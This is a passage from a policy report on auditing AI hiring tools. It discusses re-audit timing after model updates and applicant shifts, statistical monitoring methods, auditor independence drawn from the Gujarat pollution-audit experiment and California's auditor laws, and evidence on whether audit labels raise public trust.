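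The delay can be longer when the auditor pools old and new data. Suppose a tool selects 30% of both men and women until an update lowers the rate for women to 24%, a ratio of 0.8. If the update happened six months before the audit, a year of pooled data would show 27% for women and a ratio of 0.9. In one example in its rules, New York City lets an employer use three years of its own data, which would raise the ratio to 0.97. Auditors should therefore report the most recent months separately. Some of the city's repeat audits appear to have reused the previous year's data, in which case they could not have found a new fault.

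A yearly rule also does not account for changes made to a tool between audits. Neither Local Law 144 nor the city's rules specify when an updated tool needs a new audit, so an employer could argue that last month's audit still covers a tool whose model has since been replaced.

### When the model changes

The case for auditing after a change is strongest for tools built on language models, because a new model can reverse the direction of a bias. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. A vendor that upgraded from one to the next would have needed a separate audit report for each model.

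A model may also change while keeping the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in an invented startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. Taken together, the nine effects changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. But none of the nine changes was significant on its own after correction, and the 2025 records do not confirm which model answered. A repeat five weeks after the second test detected no further change.

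Replacing a model had clearer effects. Facchini compared four models with their successors, and the pattern of bias differed in every pair. With DeepSeek's models, the gap in funding rates between elite-educated and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount funded founders received shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen. Three of the comparisons, including DeepSeek's, also span a year, so the new model may not explain the whole difference. The study concerns investment, not hiring, and an elite education is not a protected trait, but it shows how quickly an audit's results can become outdated when a model is replaced.

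The company that uses the model may get little warning. Facchini found that AI providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their own policies required six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a vendor that had changed nothing would have received answers from a different model. Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact version in every response, which would at least let an auditor see when the model changed.

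Defining which changes are material is hard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that each audit of a frontier AI company list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the audit lapse when one of them changes. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should require recertification. A bias audit could use the same approach, but if every small edit counted, a vendor that updated its tool weekly would need 52 audits a year.

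A quick comparison can show which updates need a full audit. Before release, the vendor scores the same logged applications with the old and new versions and compares the selection rates for each group. Because the applicants are identical, any difference comes from the update or from randomness in the model's answers. The vendor can also rerun a fixed set of paired tests. If the answers differ in about 7% of 24,000 pairs, such a test would usually detect a gap of roughly half a percentage point. Neither check requires waiting for new applicants. In the EU, however, the vendor may have had to delete the sensitive data needed to group the old applications.

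### When the people change

A system can become more or less fair without any update. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a tool's selection rates for different groups can diverge when the share of qualified people changes in one group, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a tool selects 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. If half the men and half the women are qualified, it selects 35% of each. If the share of women who are qualified falls to 30%, perhaps because the employer starts advertising somewhere new, the tool selects 25% of women, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's drops to 0.71. If the system is audited only when its software changes, this shift would not trigger an audit.

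Liu studied property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county updates its assessed home values every three years, and it had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessed value about 27% lower relative to its price. Before the next update, this difference narrowed to 23% because prices rose faster in cheaper neighbourhoods, even though no assessed value had changed. A new algorithm that the county introduced later removed about half of the bias in Chicago but made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to changes in the market instead of held at fixed intervals. For a hiring tool, the closest equivalent to a market change is a change in who applies.

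The longest study of drift comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.57 million operations. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes, and the gap between Black and white patients widened for pneumonia. Other gaps stayed the same or narrowed. For pneumonia, the gap in calibration between men and women shrank even as the gap in accuracy grew.

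Davis and colleagues also tested a system that recalibrated the models whenever their overall performance declined. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size when predicting readmission, limited the gap's growth when predicting deaths, and had no effect on it when predicting pneumonia. Men made up 91% of the patients, so a model could improve overall without improving for women. Vendors should therefore check for bias even after an update meant to improve accuracy.

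These studies are thin evidence on how quickly hiring tools drift, because none of them follows a hiring tool's impact ratios month by month in real use. The medical study covers a decade of gradual trends, Facchini's main comparison uses two dates a year apart, and the property study concerns house prices. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the bias changed direction between the test and three months of live use, but some of that may have been chance. The studies show that a bias can change within a year, but not how often this happens.

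### How much data monitoring needs

Continuous monitoring should reduce the delay, but an employer may not have enough applicants to detect a fault quickly. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to compare two selection rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For rates of 30% and 24%, n is about 855 people in each group. For a larger gap, such as 30% against 15%, n is about 118.

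| Applicants per group each month | Time to detect 30% against 24% | Time to detect 30% against 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 8½ months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 26 days | 4 days |

New York City's rules include the example of an employment agency whose six months of data are not enough for a statistically significant audit.

Checking more often does not create more data. If the employer with 100 applicants per group tested each month's figures separately, each test would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the fall to 24%. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, the employer would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in 12 independent monthly tests. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 12 would bring that chance back to about 5%, but each test would then detect the real fall only about 3% of the time.

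#### Sequential tests

Sequential tests solve the false-alarm problem by letting evidence build up from one applicant to the next. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that a tool is unfair. The gambler starts with $1. Each time the tool has judged one more man and one more woman, the gambler's wealth W changes as follows:

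new W = old W × [1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)]

Y₁ is 1 if the tool selected the man and 0 if it did not, Y₂ is defined the same way for the woman, and λ is the share of the money the gambler stakes. If λ is 0.15, the money grows by 15% when the tool selects only the man, shrinks by 15% when it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the gambler can expect no profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise an alarm at $20, and the overall risk of a false alarm will be at most 5%.

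With selection rates of 30% and 24%, a betting test that used the best stake would need about 660 pairs of applicants on average to detect the gap, or six and a half months at 100 applicants per group a month. In practice, the test has to estimate the stake from the data, which takes longer. It is still much faster than waiting for a yearly audit if the gap is large or the employer has many applicants.

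Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without correction, the conventional tests raised far too many false alarms. With correction, they usually took longer than the betting test to detect an unfair model. In one experiment, a fair model was replaced with an unfair one partway through, and the betting test's error rate still stayed within the promised limit. However, the test is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and then closes again.

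Monitoring is slower when a regulator allows a small gap between groups. If the limit is five percentage points and the true gap is six, the test has to detect an excess of one point, which takes roughly 36 times as many people as distinguishing six points from zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that audits of systems near the limit often ended without a verdict. Comparing error rates among qualified people was even harder because there were fewer people to test.

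A monitor's settings also affect what it catches. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up how far a model's fairness gap exceeds 0.1 and raises an alarm when the total is large enough. The test simulated drift in 21 combinations of model and dataset. The monitor flagged nine combinations almost immediately because their gaps were too large from the start, flagged five after seven or eight steps, and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 0.01 to nearly 0.13, but the total excess stayed too small to raise an alarm. An outside auditor should therefore approve the settings in advance and check later that the company did not change them or ignore an alarm.

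### Weighing the cost

Two outside audits a year cost twice as much as one and cut the average delay from six months to three. Four a year double the cost again and cut the delay by another six weeks. For the employer with 100 applicants per group each month, a quarterly audit would also cover only 300 people in each group and would have less than a 40% chance of detecting the fall to 24%.

Automated checks are a better use of money between yearly audits because they cost little to repeat once the code is written. An outside auditor's time is more useful for conducting interviews, reviewing documents and watching how recruiters use the tool. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for frontier AI companies, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

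### A schedule for a hiring tool

| When | What to do | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | full bias audit, using paired tests and other employers' data if there are no real decisions yet | outside auditor | judgement, though Local Law 144 also requires an audit before use |
| Before a new model, prompt, training set or cut-off goes live | compare the old and new versions on the same applications and paired tests | vendor or employer, using tests that the auditor has approved | evidence that new models change bias; the list of changes is judgement |
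| Every month | count applicants and selections by group and position, and update a sequential test | employer, with the vendor's help | the arithmetic supports a sequential test; the monthly interval is judgement |
| Within 30 days of an alarm or a large change in who applies | find the cause and recommend whether to suspend the tool | outside auditor | evidence that bias can change without an update; the deadline is judgement |
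| Every year | full audit, including the place of use and the monitoring records | outside auditor | judgement, in line with existing rules |

The employer and auditor also need to agree in advance on how large a change should trigger a full audit. A reasonable starting point would be a drop of 0.05 or more in any group's impact ratio when the updated system is run on the same applications, provided the group is large enough to rule out chance. This threshold is a judgement too, and the auditor should revise it after seeing how much the ratio varies when nothing has changed.

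Small employers will rarely collect enough data for a useful monthly test of their own. Their vendor could run the test on combined data from employers that use the same model and cut-off for similar jobs, while each employer keeps its own counts for the yearly audit. A system that influences detention or welfare payments may justify more frequent outside audits than a hiring tool, because six months of wrong decisions would do more harm.

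## Are outside auditors more objective?

An outside audit is worth paying for only if the auditor is willing to report a bad result. Outsiders did not build the system, but many earn their living from the companies they audit. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that private auditors there reported far more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them and other engineers re-checked their work. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI auditors.

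### Independence in form and in fact

An auditor is independent in form if it meets the written rules, for example by owning no shares in the auditee and having played no part in building the tool. It is independent in fact if it would report the same result whatever the auditee wanted to hear. Much depends on who makes four decisions:

| Decision | How an auditee can use it to influence the result |
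|---|---|
| Who does the audit | hire a firm with a reputation for leniency |
| Who pays, and when | hold back part of the fee, or next year's contract, until it has seen the findings |
| What the audit covers | leave out the product, group or workplace most likely to have a problem |
| Who sees the results | publish a good report and keep a bad one private |

New York City's rules specify the calculations but largely leave the other decisions to employers and vendors. An auditor could probably comply while relying on one vendor for much of its income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many organisations that assess AI models are small and therefore vulnerable to such dependence.

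### How an honest auditor can become lenient

Bias auditors make many choices that have no single right answer. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring tool's impact ratio for women is 0.76 at the employer's own cut-off, 0.82 at the median score, and 0.85 in data pooled from several employers. All three figures are correct. An auditor who hopes to work for the employer again may sincerely come to believe that the pooled figure is best, because it uses the most data.

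Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. On this view, a rule against lying does little to prevent bias, because biased auditors do not think they are lying.

Audits can also become more lenient without any auditor changing their mind. Suppose half of all auditors honestly believe a vendor's weak test data is good enough, and half would refuse it. A vendor that approaches three auditors at random has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one who accepts. If every vendor did this and hired an auditor who accepts whenever it found one, seven in eight audits would come from the more lenient half.

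Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment affects judgement. In a 2011 paper summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate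 reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. Over two years, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

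- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

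Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

| Result | Plants hired their own auditors | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
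| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings exceeded the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare the same firm's readings under each system. These readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

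More accurate reports seem to have led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

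The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not test each separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not assign the bonus at random. They also found tentative evidence that a recent re-check made auditors more accurate even at plants outside the new system. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

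### What carries over to AI

The experiment compared outside auditors under two sets of incentives and showed that their objectivity can depend heavily on who hires, pays and checks them. Most bias auditors work under incentives closer to Gujarat's old system. The experiment did not compare outside auditors with companies' own staff, so it cannot show that outsiders are more objective than insiders.

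Bias audits should be easier to re-check than pollution readings. A second auditor can repeat the calculation on the same records and should get the same answer, while pollution varies from day to day. But if an employer has left rejected applicants out of the records, both auditors will make the same mistake. Gujarat's re-checkers avoided this by taking their own samples. For a hiring tool, the equivalent would be access to the original logs.

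A pollution reading also has a true value, while the result of a bias audit depends partly on the choice of groups, cut-off and period. A re-check could show that an auditor miscalculated a ratio, but not that the auditor should have used a different one, unless somebody had fixed the method in advance. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore require much more detailed standards than most bias audits have now.

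The effect on pollution is less likely to carry over to AI audits than the effect on reports. Gujarat's regulator punished serious polluters, and in the year before the experiment about 10% of the plants lost their utility supply at least once. New York City's law has no penalty for a low impact ratio. More honest audits of hiring tools might reduce bias, but only if regulators, applicants or customers acted on the results.

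### Public and paid audits of AI products

Bad publicity can give a company a reason to act. The 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru named three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, whose face analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The companies had not hired the auditors and could not stop them from publishing. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, the error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%.

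The retest shows that Amazon and Kairos had higher error rates than the named companies, but not whether they had improved less, because nobody had measured them the first time. The named companies might also have been working on the problem already, or have tuned their software to a test they knew about. Even so, the improvements at all three were large enough to make it plausible that the audit had some effect.

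The best-known paid audits of hiring products are those of pymetrics and HireVue, and both became controversial in 2021. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes how the pymetrics auditors examined the company's code and ran it on deliberately biased data. They presented their full method and results at an academic conference, so other researchers could see what they had tested. The dispute over funding and authorship was about independence, but the audit was also limited in scope. The auditors tested whether the company's bias correction worked as described but did not examine how real applicants fared, so their audit could not have ruled out the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

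HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Alex Engler, a policy researcher who had read the report, objected that it covered only one use of the product and did not examine the facial analysis that HireVue had been criticized for.

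This kind of audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is honest, because the client can present the auditor's correct answer to a narrow question as a verdict on the whole product. Readers can catch the exaggeration only if they can see the report. An audit contract should therefore let the auditor publish the scope and main findings, and correct any public statement that misrepresents them.

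*Who Audits the Auditors?* also surveyed the wider field, identifying 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was closely related, and receiving 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 16 had worked as contractors, 12 as employees of the audited company, and 11 as outsiders with no contract, and some had held more than one of these roles. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

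The survey recorded what auditors did and thought in 2022 but did not measure their accuracy. The researchers recommended formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The closest thing to a newer test of auditor quality is the New York State Comptroller's review of New York City's published audits. But the Comptroller checked compliance with the law and did not repeat the auditors' measurements, so the review gives no error rate for the profession.

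### California's rules for AI auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, both of which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to MLex (2026). The first will create a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

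To register, an auditor must pay a fee and submit information that includes any certifications it holds and a description of its methods. There is no entrance exam, although the auditor must assign people who are competent to do the work. The main rules on independence still leave the auditee with considerable influence:

| Rule in AB 1405 | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| The auditor must have no financial, business or employment interest likely to impair its independence | The auditee can choose the auditor and pay a reasonable fee |
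| The auditor cannot evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran | The auditor can evaluate a competitor's product, unless this creates another conflict |
| Individual auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit | They can accept one as soon as the audit ends |
| Former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work in which they had a material role | They can audit a part of the business in which they had no such role |
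| The report must state the audit's limits and any gaps in access | The auditee can keep the report private, unless another law requires disclosure |

Earlier drafts of the law would have barred auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The shorter ban in the final law is a weakness because an auditor who hopes for a job with the auditee can wait until the report is finished before asking.

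Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors cannot retaliate against employees who do. The state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the Attorney General. But the law does not require the state to re-check a sample of audits, an important part of the Gujarat reform, so regulators will depend heavily on complaints.

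#### Does a bias test count?

AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law. A calculation of selection rates alone probably falls outside this definition, because it measures how a tool treated applicants, not how well the employer controls the tool. California does not require employers to calculate these rates, although its employment regulations encourage testing.

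A broader bias audit is more likely to count. An auditor might examine whether an employer's procedures for testing a tool, correcting disparities and supervising recruiters are good enough to comply with California's discrimination law. Those procedures are internal controls, and one can reasonably argue that the employer needs them to comply. An audit done only to satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 would not count, because that is not California law.

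The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can adopt regulations and should settle the question before 2029. Until it does, a cautious bias auditor would register. The agency should also clarify whether the ban on unregistered audits covers academics and journalists, since it applies to any "person". Academics and journalists can rarely see a company's internal controls, so the ban probably doesn't cover the tests they usually run from outside.

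#### Independent verification organisations

The second law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a more selective status for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these "independent verification organisations". They may charge the company they assess a market rate, but their pay cannot depend on the result. They must reach their conclusions free from the company's control and report each year any funding changes that affect their independence.

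The ban on results-based pay removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still favour a company that could hire someone else next year. Audits are also voluntary under SB 813. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This should discourage companies from treating a favourable audit as legal immunity.

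### Certification standards and business objections

A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. Both standards concern how a company manages AI, so a certificate does not mean that anyone has measured a hiring tool's selection rates. The company also normally chooses and pays its certifier, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

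Business groups have objected that regulation is developing faster than the auditing profession. In a letter opposing a 2025 draft of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance (2025) argued that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. It also argued that California's rules, combined with a bill to require audits, would bypass the international process for writing standards, and that companies could manage high-risk AI better through established tools such as impact assessments. The alliance's members include Workday, the defendant in the *Mobley* case.

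The shortage of auditors is a reasonable concern. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* quotes a similar warning that "the marketplace may not fully be there" for employers who want credible outsiders to test their systems. But a shortage is a better argument against requiring audits immediately than against registering the people who already sell them. The final version of AB 1405 allows more than two years before registration becomes compulsory and directs auditors to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

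The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups also opposed AB 1405, but they wanted auditors to be independent, certified and legally accountable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes their letter in *SB 813* (2026) and infers that the lack of rules for auditors has been the main obstacle to mandatory audits in California. By then, the legislature had considered several mandates without enacting one. A pending bill, AB 1018, proposed requiring developers of systems that make important decisions about people to hire independent auditors. If the committee is right, the new register removes one of the main arguments against such a mandate.

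Impact assessments are a poor substitute for independent audits, because companies usually write their own. They help identify risks early, and an outside auditor could then check whether the company had examined the right risks.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees: companies pay into a fund that pays the auditors | part of the successful Gujarat package | companies can still shop for a lenient auditor |
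| Assigned auditors: a regulator chooses, ideally at random | part of the Gujarat package, and later state policy there | needs enough qualified auditors with no conflicts |
| Re-checks of a random sample | part of the Gujarat package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | need the original data and a fixed method |
| Public auditors: government staff do the work | New York's regulator missed problems that state auditors found | depends on budgets, skills and political priorities |
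| Rotation: a company must change auditors every few years | a three-year limit did not stop false reports in Gujarat | the company still chooses the next auditor |
| Liability: auditors face penalties for bad work | the threat of being struck off did not stop false reports in Gujarat | works only if somebody detects bad work |

Rotation and liability are the most familiar of these remedies, but both were already in place when Gujarat's auditors filed false reports. Liability failed there partly because the regulator barely reviewed the audits. Suppose a bias auditor would earn $20,000 by keeping a client happy with a misleading report, and would lose $200,000 of business if the state discovered it. The misleading report is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Re-checking 20% of audits would make it unprofitable, provided the re-checks were good enough to catch the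 problem.

The remedies also depend on each other, as Duflo and colleagues explain. A pooled fee does little if companies can still pick the auditor. Assigning auditors fails if the fee is too low to cover the work, and a generous fee alone still allows secret side payments. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators of advanced AI models, but this funding would need to be combined with assignment to stop companies from shopping for auditors.

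A city such as New York could try all of these measures on a small scale. Employers and vendors would pay a fixed fee to the city, which would assign an auditor at random from an approved list and re-check a fifth of the reports. That would have been about nine of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. The 11 firms that produced those reports would be enough to start with, though some vendors might have conflicts with several of them. If the city first introduced the system for a randomly chosen half of the employers, it could also produce the experimental evidence on AI auditors that is now missing.

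Where companies continue to choose their own auditors, a single three-year term that they cannot renew or end early would be a useful compromise. The auditor's findings would then not affect how long it kept the contract. The auditor should be paid whatever the result and send the full report directly to the regulator. A reputation for leniency could still attract other clients, so the regulator would need to re-check some reports.

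## Do audits build public trust?

People say they want independent checks on AI, and several experiments have found that a label or a mention of an audit makes them trust a system or company somewhat more. There is much less evidence that audits help people distinguish fair systems from unfair ones. This matters because a lenient auditor's report could raise trust as much as an honest one until somebody discovered the problem.

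### Four ways to measure support

Studies of how the public reacts to audits measure at least four different things:

| Outcome | Example for a hiring tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for audits | people want employers to have the tool audited | whether an audit would change their opinion of an employer |
| Trust | applicants rate an employer as more trustworthy if it mentions an audit | whether they would act differently |
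| Use | more people apply, or accept the tool's decision | whether the tool treats them fairly |
| Deserved trust | trust rises after a good audit and falls after a bad one | whether the audit itself was accurate |

Suppose applicants give each of two hiring tools an average trust rating of 49 out of 100. One tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other 0.60. If a label raises both ratings to 58, it has increased trust without helping anyone choose between them. It would have helped if trust had risen to 60 for the first tool and dropped to 35 for the second.

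People can seldom make this distinction without help. Pfeuffer (2025) notes in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* that users can hardly judge from the information they now have whether an AI system deserves trust. Job applicants also rarely choose which tool screens them. They can decide not to apply, but this may harm them more than it harms the employer.

### What people say they want

Brundage and colleagues, who argue for independent expert evaluation of AI, say American polling suggests that the public prefers it to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct testing by the government. Many Americans also doubt the industry's motives. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about regulations that the AI industry had proposed. Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly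 meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants compared approaches to AI regulation whose features varied at random, which let the researchers work out which features mattered to them. Participants strongly supported regulating AI, and generally preferred safety to innovation, public governance to private self-regulation, and international to national rules. This suggests that many people would dislike a system in which vendors choose their own auditors, but the experiment did not compare types of auditor.

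Another American survey found the most support for multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, although respondents also considered it very important for the United States to lead in AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The public therefore has no settled favourite overseer, and its preference probably depends on which options a survey offers. Self-assessment by companies rates poorly in all of these results.

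The largest survey of general trust in AI, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries in 2025, according to a fact-checking log, *R0031/2026-03-29/C001 — Self-Audit* (2026). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. The survey did not measure the effect of audits, but they are unlikely to explain that gap, since few people anywhere have seen one.

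All these surveys record preferences that people can state without acting on them. Someone can sincerely want every hiring tool audited and still never look for an audit before applying for a job.

### Labels and seals

A certification label can tell people about an audit they haven't read. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing Swiss label for digital services on 302 adults whose ages and genders matched the Swiss population. To earn the label, a service must satisfy auditors on 35 criteria: 12 on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on fair treatment of users.

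Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label and asked participants to rate the same systems again with it.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
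|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they describe as small to medium. These are measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes. Measured in standard deviations of the original ratings, the rise in high-stakes trust is only about 0.3. People still trusted high-stakes AI with a label less than low-stakes AI without one.

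The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label. Participants who had just read about the label may have guessed how their second rating was expected to change.

It is also unclear what the extra trust was for. Most of the label's criteria had nothing to do with bias, and although 81% of participants preferred an AI system that had the label, only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. Of the 12 people the researchers interviewed, only two said that "fair user interaction", the label's name for its fairness criteria, covered what they had expected. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Using this label on a hiring tool could amount to audit-washing, because an applicant could easily take it as proof that the tool treats women and men alike, when the auditor had mostly checked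 encryption and privacy.

#### A newer test with a comparison group

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three further experiments. In the first, one group saw a certification label and another did not, which answers the main objection to the Swiss design. The label raised trust and people's intention to use the AI. It appeared to work mainly by making the system seem competent and reliable, and less by creating any emotional attachment. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI worked better than plain ones.

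The researchers recruited just 128 participants for the first experiment, through social media and direct messages. Their average age was 28, about nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, and two-thirds lived in Germany. The experiment is evidence that labels can raise trust, but it is a poor guide to how much they would raise it among job applicants in general.

In the third experiment, seeing a labelled system also lowered trust in an unlabelled one. That would be useful if unlabelled systems were usually worse. In New York City, however, an employer may have no published audit because the law does not cover its software, and it would lose trust along with employers that were hiding a bad result.

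#### When a seal has no effect

Not every experiment has found a benefit. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to highlight only the flattering results. Trust increased among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, though this may partly be because some people are more trusting than others. Participants wanted seals that verified the system more than any other kind, but also understood them the least.

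The result fits the argument in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. New York's system is weak on both counts, because companies choose their own auditors and a low impact ratio has no automatic consequence.

#### Outside audits and self-audits

A 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people tested reactions to AI audits using an information treatment and a conjoint design. Participants rewarded firms for having audits, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. In Scharowski and colleagues' interviews, people wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify, but most working bias auditors would not meet that standard. An outside audit might therefore lose some of its advantage if people learned who paid for it.

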